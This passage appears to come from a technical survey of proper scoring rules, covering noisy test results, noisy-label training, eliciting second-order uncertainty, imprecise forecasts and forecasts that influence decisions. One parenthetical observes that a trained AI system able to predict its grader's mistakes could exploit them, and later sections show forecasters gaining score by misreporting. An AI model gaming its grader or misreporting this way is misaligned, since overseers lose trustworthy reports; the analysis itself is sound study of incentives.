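| True result | Noisy result negative | Noisy result positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Positive | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The inverse of the 95% test's noise matrix, which would remove the noise, has entries of 0.95/0.9 and −0.05/0.9, the two values of w. These entries can serve as multipliers for payments, because a payment can be negative, but they can't serve as probabilities of flipping a test result, because a probability can't be negative. Any payment scheme designed for the perfect test therefore has a counterpart for the 95% test with the same expected payment for every belief and every report.

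Noise of this kind is harmless whenever its matrix has *full rank*, meaning that different distributions of the true result always lead to different distributions of the noisy one. A laboratory that sometimes mixes up viruses, bacteria and allergies usually meets this condition, but one that can't tell viruses from allergies at all does not, because its results would look the same if all the viral cases were allergies.

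An estimate relies on a single result, which may be wrong. The incentive depends on what the forecaster expects beforehand, and in that expectation the errors cancel exactly. If a test is right 51% of the time, a positive result moves someone who was undecided only from 50% to 51%, yet the expected score is still p² − (r − p)².

The cost is in the size of the payments. These are the payments for a report of 0.8 at different accuracies:

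| Accuracy of the test | Payment if positive | Payment if negative | Expected payment for a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 1.05 | −0.73 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 1.49 | −1.17 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 4.16 | −3.84 | 0.64 |
| 51% | 40.16 | −39.84 | 0.64 |

With the 51% test, the doctor wins or loses about 40 on nearly a coin toss, and reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 improves the expected payment by 0.01. A perfect test gives the same improvement, but only someone who cares about nothing except the expected payment would respond to both tests in the same way.

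Many askers can't make payments that large. If the score has to stay within fixed limits, the patient must shrink all the payments, and the 51% test then provides only a fiftieth of the incentive that a perfect test would. A ban on negative payments can also rule out an exact counterpart. Azrieli and colleagues consider a scheme that pays 1 if a drug works on a patient and 0 if it doesn't. Someone certain that the drug never works expects 0 from it. The 95% test would still come back positive 5% of the time, so the only non-negative payments with an expected value of 0 are 0 for both results. Adding a constant to every payment gets around the ban, but the asker then pays more on average.

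### Training on wrong labels

The same problem arises in machine learning when some labels in a data set are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies yes-or-no labels that flip at random, at one rate when the true label is yes and another when it is no. The paper replaces the loss on each example with a weighted difference. If both rates are 5%, the corrected loss is 0.95/0.9 times the loss under the given label, minus 0.05/0.9 times the loss under the opposite label. On average, this equals the loss under the true label. The weights are again the values of w, and the method works for any bounded loss.

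The corrected loss varies more than the original, so the forecaster needs more data to learn from it. Part of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − the sum of the two flip rates), which is 1/(b − a) in the notation above. The negative weight can also make the loss non-convex and therefore harder to minimise, though squared and logistic loss remain convex. On one artificial data set, their methods classified over 88% of cases correctly after 40% of the labels had been flipped.

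In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) apply the correction to forecasters. They prove that any strictly proper score, once adjusted with Natarajan and colleagues' weights, remains strictly proper when a noisy stand-in replaces the truth. The logarithmic score, or any other strictly proper score, can therefore replace the quadratic one, as long as its payments are finite. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a related method that puts an unbiased stand-in for the truth directly into a proper score. With the quadratic score the two methods coincide, because w(Y) is such a stand-in.

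Later work keeps the correction and focuses on how to obtain the flip rates. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) corrects a different family of training objectives so that training on noisy data produces the same network as training on clean data, but only if the flip rates are known or estimated correctly. According to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), some methods estimate the whole matrix of flip probabilities, for example with a network trained on the noisy data. All of these methods assume a fixed matrix. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) distinguishes noise that is the same for every class, depends on the true class, or varies from one example to the next, and calls the last two more realistic. When the noise varies by example, no single pair of weights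 is right for every example.

### Forecasts checked against imperfect observations

Weather forecasters rarely know the true weather, so they compare their forecasts with thermometer readings, radar data or computer reconstructions, all of which contain errors. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, a 2024 text on combining models with observations, notes that scoring against noisy observations generally favours forecasts that are too spread out. Suppose a forecaster's belief about tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve with variance 4, and the thermometer adds an independent error with variance 1. The readings will have variance 5, so the forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting a variance of 5 instead of 4.

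Christopher Ferro proposed a correction in 2017, which Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, set out and extend. For a bell-curve forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the corrected logarithmic score is, apart from a constant,

−log σ − [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2σ²)

where ω² is the variance of the thermometer's error. The error inflates the squared miss by ω² on average, and the formula takes that amount off again. The best report is then the honest one, with variance 4.

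Naveau and Bessac propose an alternative score that varies less. Given a reading, they work out how likely each true temperature is and average the ordinary score over those possibilities. This requires a distribution for the true temperature as well as for the thermometer's error, which makes the score risky as an incentive. If the patient starts out undecided between virus and bacterium and uses this method with the 95% test, a positive test counts as 0.95 and a negative one as 0.05. The doctor who believes 0.8 would then do best to report 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 0.74, because the payment depends partly on the patient's initial opinion. Ferro's correction avoids this problem because it uses only the instrument's error.

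In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) show how much results can depend on which data are treated as the truth. They compared AI weather models with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF, using two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contains 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. Two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, clearly beat the physics-based forecasts when judged by the second reconstruction, but did worse on records at some times of day when judged by the first.

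Wessel and colleagues then treated each reconstruction in turn as a noisy copy of the other and corrected the Brier score for the noise. The AI models scored better both times, and also when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

Ferro's correction assumes that, once the truth is fixed, the observation error is independent of the forecast. This can fail because a temperature close to the old record is easy to misclassify, and forecasts are also unsure on such days. Wessel and colleagues therefore let the error rates depend on the forecast. That gives the right score on average, but the score is no longer proper because changing the forecast also changes the correction. This does little harm when the forecasts already exist, but it would be a poor way to pay a forecaster who knew the formula. Wessel and colleagues also treat the corrected score as unreliable when 1 minus the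 sum of the two error rates is below 0.05, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

### When the assumed error rates are wrong

The results so far assume that the doctor and the patient use the same measurement model. Suppose the patient uses the weights for the 95% accuracy stated on the box, but the doctor knows that the test is right only 80% of the time. A doctor who is 80% sure of a bacterium expects a positive test with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The doctor's best report is the expected value of w, which is (0.68 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.70.

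| Doctor's belief | Best report if the patient assumes 95% and the doctor believes 80% | Best report if the patient assumes 80% and the doctor believes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.10 |

If the patient underrates the test, some of the doctor's best reports fall below 0 or above 1, which reveals the mistake. If the patient overrates it, every report looks reasonable, and keeping records would not help. Suppose the doctor's beliefs are accurate and the doctor reports 0.70 for many patients. Then 68% of their tests will be positive, which is what someone who trusts the box would expect, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.68.

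The incentive holds as long as the two people agree, even if they are both wrong. If both wrongly believe the box, the doctor who believes 0.8 still does best to report 0.8, but the average payment will differ from what the doctor expects.

An accuracy that is correct on average isn't enough if the doctor can tell where the test does badly. Suppose the test is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for patients who have already taken antibiotics. For such a patient, a doctor who believes 0.8 should report 0.57. (A grader whose mistakes a trained AI system can predict creates the same difficulty.)

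It gets worse if the doctor has a private opinion about the test's accuracy and the patient doesn't know what it is. All of these doctors expect a positive test with probability 0.68:

| Probability of a bacterium | Accuracy the doctor expects of the test |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 1 | 68% |

No score based on the test result can distinguish between beliefs that give that result the same probability, even if the patient also asks the doctor how accurate the test is, since the accuracy is now a second hidden fact. Uncertainty about the accuracy is harmless if it is unrelated to the cause and the patient knows the doctor's average estimate of the accuracy. For example, a doctor who thinks the test is equally likely to be 95% or 65% accurate should give the same report as one who is sure it is 80% accurate.

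The patient can still elicit which cause the doctor thinks is more likely, without knowing the test's accuracy, if the test errs equally often in both directions and less than half the time. A positive result is then more likely than not exactly when a bacterial cause is. This can fail when the error rates are unequal, as Natarajan and colleagues' analysis of thresholds implies. For example, if a test misses 40% of bacterial infections and never gives a false alarm, a doctor who is 80% sure of a bacterial cause expects a positive result with probability 0.48, and so would bet on a negative one.

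### Finding out the error rates

The obvious remedy is to try the test on patients whose cause of illness a laboratory has already established. Those patients must resemble the ones whose cause is unknown. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report from a project that used corrected scores for forecasts of scientific replications, describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

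Liu and Chen show that error rates can sometimes be worked out without knowing the true cause of any patient's illness. Suppose many patients each take three tests with the same error rates, and the tests' mistakes are independent among patients with the same cause. The frequencies with which a given test is positive, a given pair are both positive, and all three are positive provide three equations in three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of patients with a bacterial infection.

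The equations have two solutions. If 60% of patients have a bacterial infection and the tests are right 80% of the time, one test is positive in 56% of cases, two tests are both positive in 40%, and three are all positive in about 31%. The frequencies are the same if 40% of patients have an infection and the tests are *wrong* 80% of the time. Liu and Chen therefore need outside information on whether bacterial infections make up more or less than half of the cases. Results from four or more tests would not settle this.

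The independence assumption is also essential. If the three tests come from one faulty batch and always fail together, they agree in every case, and the equations give error rates of zero.

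## How sure the forecaster is of its own probabilities

Two forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The first has examined the coin and is certain it is fair. The second knows only that it came from a joke shop that sells two-headed and two-tailed coins, and thinks the two kinds equally likely. After one toss, the second forecaster would know how every later toss will land, while the first would still give heads a 50% chance even after ten heads in a row. No score based on a single toss can distinguish the two forecasters, because both give that toss the same probabilities.

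Let θ be the coin's chance of landing heads. If the asker sees only tosses, θ is a hidden fact, and a belief about it is a *second-order belief*, a probability distribution over probabilities. The measurement model is that a toss lands heads with probability θ. Scoring a forecast of one toss can therefore elicit only the mean of θ, which is 0.5 for both forecasters.

### A second toss

The forecaster who is sure the coin is fair gives two tosses a 50% chance of matching, while the joke-shop forecaster is certain that they will match. So before tossing the coin twice, the asker can ask how likely the first toss is to land heads and how likely the two tosses are to match. If the asker applies the quadratic score to each answer, the joke-shop forecaster expects 1 for answering the second question honestly and only 0.75 for answering 0.5.

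The answers also reveal the variance of θ. For a forecaster whose belief about θ has mean m and variance v, the chance of a match is

E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = m² + (1 − m)² + 2v.

With m = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 2v, so v is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Uncertainty that would remain if θ were known is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty about θ is called *epistemic*. Both forecasters give the result of one toss a variance of 0.25, which is all aleatoric for the first and all epistemic for the second.

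The difference matters when combining forecasts. In an example from *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014), Bob says a coin is fair and Carol says heads is ten times as likely as tails. Suppose both started out thinking every value of θ equally likely, and Carol has since seen 19 heads in 20 tosses. If Bob has seen no tosses, the chance of heads given their pooled evidence is 0.91. If he has seen 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, that chance is 0.51.

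Frongillo and colleagues recover the missing information from the question about matching. Let b be the reported chance of a match and s the sum of the squared probabilities of heads and tails. For beliefs of this kind,

n = (1 − b)/(b − s)

where n is the number of tosses the forecaster has seen, plus 2 for the starting belief. Bob's s is 0.5. If he has seen nothing, he reports b = 2/3, which gives n = 2. After 1,000 tosses he reports about 0.5005, which gives n = 1,002.

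The incentive is strict but can be weak. If Bob has seen only 18 tosses, half of them heads, his honest answer is 0.524. If he answers 0.5005, as if he had seen 1,000 tosses, his expected quadratic score falls by about 0.0005.

### How many tosses a full belief takes

Further tosses reveal more of the forecaster's belief about θ. Azrieli and colleagues prove that if one observation elicits the mean of g(θ) and another elicits the mean of h(θ), the two together elicit the mean of g(θ)h(θ), provided they are independent given θ. This holds because multiplying an unbiased estimator of g(θ) from one observation by an unbiased estimator of h(θ) from the other gives an unbiased estimator of g(θ)h(θ). So k tosses elicit the means of θ, θ², …, θᵏ.

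Two observations are also enough to find out whether the forecaster claims to know θ exactly, and if so what value they give it, because only a forecaster who is certain has a variance of zero. But they are not enough to determine the rest of the forecaster's beliefs about θ. For example, they can't distinguish a forecaster who gives a 36% chance that the coin is fair, 32% that it is two-headed and 32% that it is two-tailed from one who is sure that it lands on one particular side 90% of the time but considers either side equally likely to be the favored one.

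| Chance that all tosses match | Fair, two-headed or two-tailed | Biased 90% one way |
|---|---|---|
| Two tosses | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Three tosses | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Four tosses | 0.685 | 0.656 |

The two forecasters give the same probability to every possible result of three tosses, so a fourth toss is needed to tell them apart. Four tosses are enough to elicit any belief about the five kinds of coin they are considering. Azrieli and colleagues show that n − 1 observations are always enough when θ has n possible values, because the means of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ⁻¹ give enough equations to solve for every probability.

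If θ could be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of tosses elicits the full belief. However many tosses the asker makes, the chances of the possible results supply only finitely many equations. An asker with an endless supply of tosses could elicit everything, but could also work out θ from the frequency of heads and would no longer need the forecaster. Approximation is possible, though. If the belief has a reasonably smooth density, n tosses elicit an estimate of it whose squared error, added up over all values of θ, shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. (The limit applies when each observation has finitely many possible results, unlike a tank's serial number.)

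Asking only for a "best guess" of θ doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tosses needed. The first forecaster in the table thinks a fair coin is the most likely kind and the second rules it out, yet three tosses can't separate them. Asking for the median has the same problem. Someone certain that θ is 0.3 and someone who thinks the coin is 70% likely to be two-tailed and 30% likely to be two-headed both expect heads with probability 0.3, but their medians for θ are 0.3 and 0. Azrieli and colleagues find that eliciting the median or mode of a hidden quantity takes as much data as eliciting the full belief.

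### Fewer reports in exchange for more observations

Extra observations also help with the older problem of properties that no score elicits as a single number. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, study scores that depend on several independent draws from the same distribution. With two draws, the score

−(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

elicits the variance from one report, because ½(Y₁ − Y₂)² equals the variance on average. The asker no longer needs the mean as well.

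Sometimes the reduction in the number of reports is much larger. Ecologists may measure how uniform a region's wildlife is by the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species. Eliciting that chance takes as many numbers as eliciting the frequency of every species if the forecaster is scored on one animal at a time, but only one number if the score depends on whether two animals match. For the expected fourth power of the outcome's distance from its mean, four reports are enough with one observation, three with two observations, and one with four. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also construct a smooth property of three-outcome distributions that cannot be elicited with a single report using any finite number of observations, even though two reports are enough with one observation.

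All this assumes that the forecaster has a definite distribution in mind and regards the draws as independent. A forecaster who is unsure of θ doesn't regard them as independent, since the first toss is evidence about the second. For such a forecaster, the variance score above elicits only the average aleatoric part of the variance. The fair-coin forecaster would report 0.25 and the joke-shop forecaster 0, although both give a single toss a variance of 0.25.

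### Families of beliefs that reveal confidence in one outcome

For some kinds of outcome, one observation is enough to elicit a forecaster's confidence. Frongillo and colleagues imagine a bird-watching project whose organizers ask volunteers how many birds of some species they see per minute. The organizers want to give more weight to volunteers who have watched for longer. They will send someone to count the birds for one minute tomorrow, and they pay volunteers for forecasts of that count.

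Suppose the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and each volunteer's belief about the rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates. Two volunteers both expect three birds, but one has the equivalent of two minutes' experience and the other has sixty, including what their shared starting belief is worth. The first gives tomorrow's count a variance of 4.5, and the second gives it 3.05. Of each variance, 3 comes from the randomness of the birds and the rest from doubt about the rate. Dividing the mean by the variance due to doubt gives each volunteer's experience, which is 3/1.5 = 2 minutes for the first and 3/0.05 = 60 minutes for the second. The project can therefore elicit the mean and the expected square of the count and calculate the experience from them.

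Coins don't allow this because a toss has only two results, so its mean fixes its entire distribution and there can be no excess. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, within families like these, one observation is enough to pool everyone's evidence if and only if forecasters who make the same prediction now would still agree with each other after seeing any further data.

The calculation depends on the assumed family being right. Suppose the birds always arrive in pairs, at an average of 1.5 pairs per minute. A volunteer who knows this perfectly expects three birds with a variance of 6, and the formula gives 3/3 = 1 minute of experience. Frongillo and colleagues therefore recommend scores for the mean and the expected square, because these two quantities remain meaningful if the model is wrong, even though the inferred experience does not.

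### Training a model to report its own doubt

Machine-learning developers want a model to give both a probability and an indication of how far off that probability may be. One popular design outputs a distribution Q over the possible values of θ. Developers train it on ordinary examples, each with a single observed label.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines a common way to score such an output, which scores each value of θ separately and averages the results using the weights in Q. The joke-shop forecaster's honest Q puts half its weight on θ = 1 and half on θ = 0. Under the quadratic score, half the weight scores 1 and the other half scores 0 whichever way the coin lands, for an average of 0.5. Claiming to be certain that the coin is fair scores 0.75, so the method rewards false certainty. More data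 doesn't change that. After two heads in three tosses, the best-scoring output is complete certainty that θ is 2/3, the same as after 2,000 heads in 3,000 tosses.

Some developers add a penalty when Q is too far from uniform. The trained model then reports some uncertainty, but how much depends on the weight the developers give the penalty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for second-order reports. The two coin forecasters are enough to rule one out, because any given report has the same expected score for both when the score depends on one toss. The paper also argues that, under certain conditions, a loss can't even be weakly proper. That claim is too strong for yes-or-no outcomes, because the quadratic loss applied to the mean of Q meets the first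 set of conditions, and an honest Q is always among its best reports, tied with every other Q that has the same mean.

They conclude that second-order uncertainty has to come from a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, because nobody observes a sample of θ values to learn from. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) show how this can go wrong in *Experts Don't Cheat*, where they gave several standard methods plenty of data from a pattern with both slow and rapid variation. A Gaussian process, which starts from a prior over possible curves, reported low uncertainty in a region where it fitted badly, because its prior had excluded the true pattern. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, had the same problem.

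### Pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues instead collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the pair, using the ordinary logarithmic score. This doesn't contradict the negative results, because the outcome is now a pair, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper for pairs.

Their name for what follows is "cheating". The model predicts the second answer after seeing the first, and if the first answer improves the prediction, the model was missing something about the question. For an answer y, they calculate

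P(y) × [P(second answer is y, given that the first was y) − P(y)].

If y is heads, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the joke-shop coin. These are the variances of θ. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predicted probabilities of pairs match their actual frequencies, the calculation gives the right variance on average over the questions that the model treats alike.

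A language model asked about digit 5641 of π, for example, may give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because there are many other good ways to answer, such as saying that the digit is odd. The probability alone doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. In tests on CIFAR-10H, a set of images labelled by many people, variances estimated from pairs were more accurate than those from a range of existing methods.

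The variance these methods measure is how much the true probabilities differ among cases that receive the same prediction, which is slightly different from a forecaster's private doubt. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these possibilities, because the labels split evenly in both. With two doctors per scan, the doctors disagree half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones.

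With k labels per scan, Ahdritz and colleagues can estimate the means of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ within each such group, much as one could from k tosses of a coin. Their method doesn't work for health outcomes that happen only once per patient, and they argue that no method could do better there without some way of telling the patients apart. The labels also have to be independent. If the second doctor copies the first, they will agree even on ambiguous scans, and the asker will mistake the ambiguity for the model's ignorance.

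Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, work out how much paired data it takes to check and correct a model that already reports a mean and a variance. They add a little random noise to both numbers, then fit smooth curves that predict the first label and the product of the two labels from the noisy report. They use the product because, for labels of 0 and 1, its average is the average of θ². The fitted curves then replace the model's original numbers. With n pairs, the error in measuring the model's miscalibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Without the noise or some similar smoothing, the error might never shrink in the worst case, so the guarantee covers only the model with noise added.

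### Forecasters who give a range

Some forecasters don't even have a second-order belief. A forecaster might say that an unfamiliar coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 but decline to say how likely the values in that range are. Statisticians call such a set of probabilities an *imprecise probability*.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that any score for imprecise forecasts has at least one of two flaws. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) summarises the flaws as follows: either honesty is not strictly best, or more precise forecasts dominate some of the imprecise ones. One forecast dominates another if it never scores worse, whatever happens, and sometimes scores better.

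The difficulty arises with the quadratic score, under which a precise report of 0.5 scores 0.75 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Suppose the forecaster may also report "between 0.3 and 0.7". If this range scores 0.7 either way, a report of 0.5 always scores higher. If it scores 0.8 either way, even a forecaster who is certain that θ is 0.5 will report the range. If it scores exactly 0.75, the two reports always score the same. Giving the range different scores for heads and tails only creates the same problem with some other precise report.

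Several proposals from 2024 and 2025 have the forecaster follow a different decision rule. A forecaster with a set of probabilities has no single expected score for each report, so they choose the report whose *worst* expected score over the set is highest. Under the quadratic score, someone whose range is 0 to 0.5 should then report 0.5, because the expected score is 0.75 whatever θ is, while any lower report would have a lower expected score if θ were 0.5.

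Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, study what can be learned from forecasters who follow this rule. They prove that, with finitely many outcomes, a bounded score and a closed convex set of probabilities, the best report for the set is also a best report for one of its members, the one whose highest achievable expected score is lowest. A score therefore can't elicit the size of the set from these forecasters. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster whose range is 0 to 0.5, one whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 and one who is certain of 0.5 all report 0.5.

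## Forecasters who influence the outcome or have other goals

The theorems above assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcome and wants only a high expected score. John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the asker can influence the event. But a forecast of heavy traffic may change the traffic by sending drivers down another road, and a forecaster may care about what people do with the forecast.

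### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster gives a wave of infections more than a 50% chance, and the wave comes only if they don't impose it. Every possible report is then wrong, because the wave never comes after a report above 50% and always comes after any other report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to show that a correct forecast may not exist. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's best report is exactly 50%, which earns 0.75, even though the wave is then certain to come.

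Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but if a forecaster puts the chance above 50%, depositors will panic and the bank will certainly fail. Both "10%" and "100%" are correct forecasts. Under the quadratic score, the first earns 0.91 on average and the second earns 1, so the forecaster gains by ruining the bank. The expected score contains the term p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable an event with probability p is. The forecaster can lower this term by causing a panic, whereas a rain forecaster can't change the chance of rain.

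The asker can avoid the first problem by requesting *conditional* forecasts of how likely a wave is with distancing and how likely it is without. The answers "0%" and "100%" are correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the asker knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the report can affect the outcome only through the decision. The guarantee would fail if the forecast also frightened people into staying home without being told to.

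### Lying about the option not taken

Conditional forecasts raise a separate problem because the asker sees the result of only one option. Suppose the patient with the cough asks the doctor how likely recovery by Friday is under treatment A and under treatment B, and will take the treatment with the higher forecast. The doctor believes A works half the time and B a quarter of the time. The patient pays the doctor the quadratic score on the forecast for the treatment taken.

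| Doctor's report | Treatment taken | Doctor's expected score | Patient's chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% | A | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 20%, B 25% | B | 0.81 | 25% |

The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed this incentive formally in 2010. The lie cuts the patient's chance of recovery from a half to a quarter, but it raises the doctor's expected score because the outcome is easier to predict under B than under A. The doctor's record would look excellent, since patients who take B do recover a quarter of the time, and the doctor's report prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened under A.

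Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every option the asker might still take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the options the asker will certainly not take. The doctor's lie is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong.

A doctor can sometimes raise their expected score by lying even about the treatment the patient takes. Suppose B works only 10% of the time but is so cheap that the patient will take it if the doctor gives it at least a 20% chance of working. If the doctor is honest, the patient takes A and the doctor's expected score is 0.75. If the doctor reports 20% for B, the patient takes B and the expected score rises to 1 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.90.

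Boeken and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. It covers every ordinary score under which a slightly false forecast of a predictable outcome can beat an honest forecast of an unpredictable one, as in the example above. For any such score, some rule for turning forecasts into decisions makes an observationally incorrect forecast score better than a correct one. So an asker who applies an ordinary score to the chosen option needs to know something about how the forecast will affect the choice. Giving every option some chance of being chosen doesn't by itself remove the problem.

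### Giving every option a chance

Suppose the patient draws lots, giving the treatment with the better forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. In the original example, the doctor's expected score is now 0.756 for honesty and 0.797 for the lie, so the doctor still does better by lying.

The patient must also divide the score by the probability of the treatment that the draw selected. The honest doctor then expects

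0.9 × (0.75/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.8125/0.1) = 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625.

The patient's probability of choosing each treatment cancels out of the doctor's expected score, so the doctor can't gain by steering the patient. Each forecast counts in full whichever treatment the patient favours, and reporting 20% for treatment A when the doctor believes 50% lowers the expected score by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The probabilities cancel in the same way in the example of the vault inspector who came 1% of the time.

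*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the asker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If the assistant might mark any question, and weights each mark by the inverse of the probability of choosing that question, students have reason to work on them all.

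The asker generally cannot avoid the risk. Two experts who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen expect the same score from every report, so no scoring rule can reward both for honesty. Chen and colleagues find an exception for a single expert, in which the asker may rule out options after certain reports. It has little practical use, because arbitrarily close to each of those reports is another that leaves every option open.

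The obvious drawback is that the asker must sometimes take what looks like the worse option. With the 90% rule, the patient's chance of recovery is 47.5% instead of 50%. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who is choosing between two software developers and must be willing to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If the experts doubt that the manager would do it, the incentive disappears. Some options, such as a treatment that would probably kill the patient, are too dangerous to try even 1% of the time.

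Reducing the risk increases the payments. If B has a 1% chance, the patient must multiply its score by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the asker's worst-case loss grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero. With a fixed budget, each option's probability must therefore be at least the largest payment before weighting divided by the budget. If that payment is 1 and the budget is 20, every option needs at least a 5% chance, so the asker can't consider more than 20 options.

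### Several experts

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. The market cancels payments for options not taken.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

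Randomising the decision doesn't necessarily repair such a market, even with a score that is strictly proper for a lone expert. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) pairs such a score with a rule that chooses each of two options with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the market's forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7 and a trader agrees with both, the trader does best by changing both to 0.75. Each trader has to pay the previous forecast's score, and the trader can reduce the expected payment by shifting the decision probabilities. Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to undo the change. Dividing scores by the probability with which the option was chosen solves this too, since neither the trader's own expected score nor the expected payment then depends on the decision probabilities.

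### Paying for good results

A patient who only wants the better treatment can get a reliable recommendation without choosing the treatment at random. If the doctor earns a fixed fee when the patient recovers and nothing otherwise, the doctor does best to recommend the treatment with the higher chance of recovery.

A single payment can also elicit how likely the recommended treatment is to work. Let r be the forecast for the treatment taken, let y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and pay

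2r·y − r².

A doctor who believes that the treatment works with probability p does best to report r = p, and then expects a score of p². The expected score is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B, so the doctor wants the patient to take A and wants to describe it accurately. Othman and Sandholm introduced this score, and Chen and Kash derive it from a general formula that also covers many other ways of choosing.

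This payment is the ordinary quadratic score with a fine of 1 if the patient doesn't recover. Such a fine wouldn't change a rain forecaster's best report, but it matters here because the report affects whether the patient recovers.

For more general goals, Boeken and colleagues reward the forecaster with the asker's benefit plus a small strictly proper score for its forecast about the option taken. The asker has to know a minimum gap between the options' expected benefits and keep the score below that gap. Otherwise the forecaster might prefer a slightly worse option that is easier to predict.

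None of these payments gives the doctor a reason to be accurate about B. Any figure for B below 50% leads the patient to choose A and earns the doctor the same payment, so the patient learns which treatment is better but not by how much.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the forecaster's error, (r − p)², and leaving out the unpredictability term p(1 − p) that makes easy options attractive. The asker doesn't know p, but can estimate the error if several people receive the same forecast and take the same treatment. If n of them do, and a fraction f recovers, the penalty is

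(f − r)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the first that is due to chance, so the average penalty is exactly (r − p)². This works with as few as two patients. If the treatment works half the time and the doctor says so, the penalty is −0.25 when exactly one patient recovers and 0.25 when both or neither do. These two cases are equally likely, so the average penalty is zero, as it is for an honest forecast of any other treatment.

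The doctor then has a strict incentive to be right about whatever the patients take, and no incentive to steer them towards B. But the doctor also has no incentive to avoid steering them, because a false report about A isn't penalised if nobody takes A. Likewise, the bank's forecaster would be indifferent between reporting "10%" and "100%".

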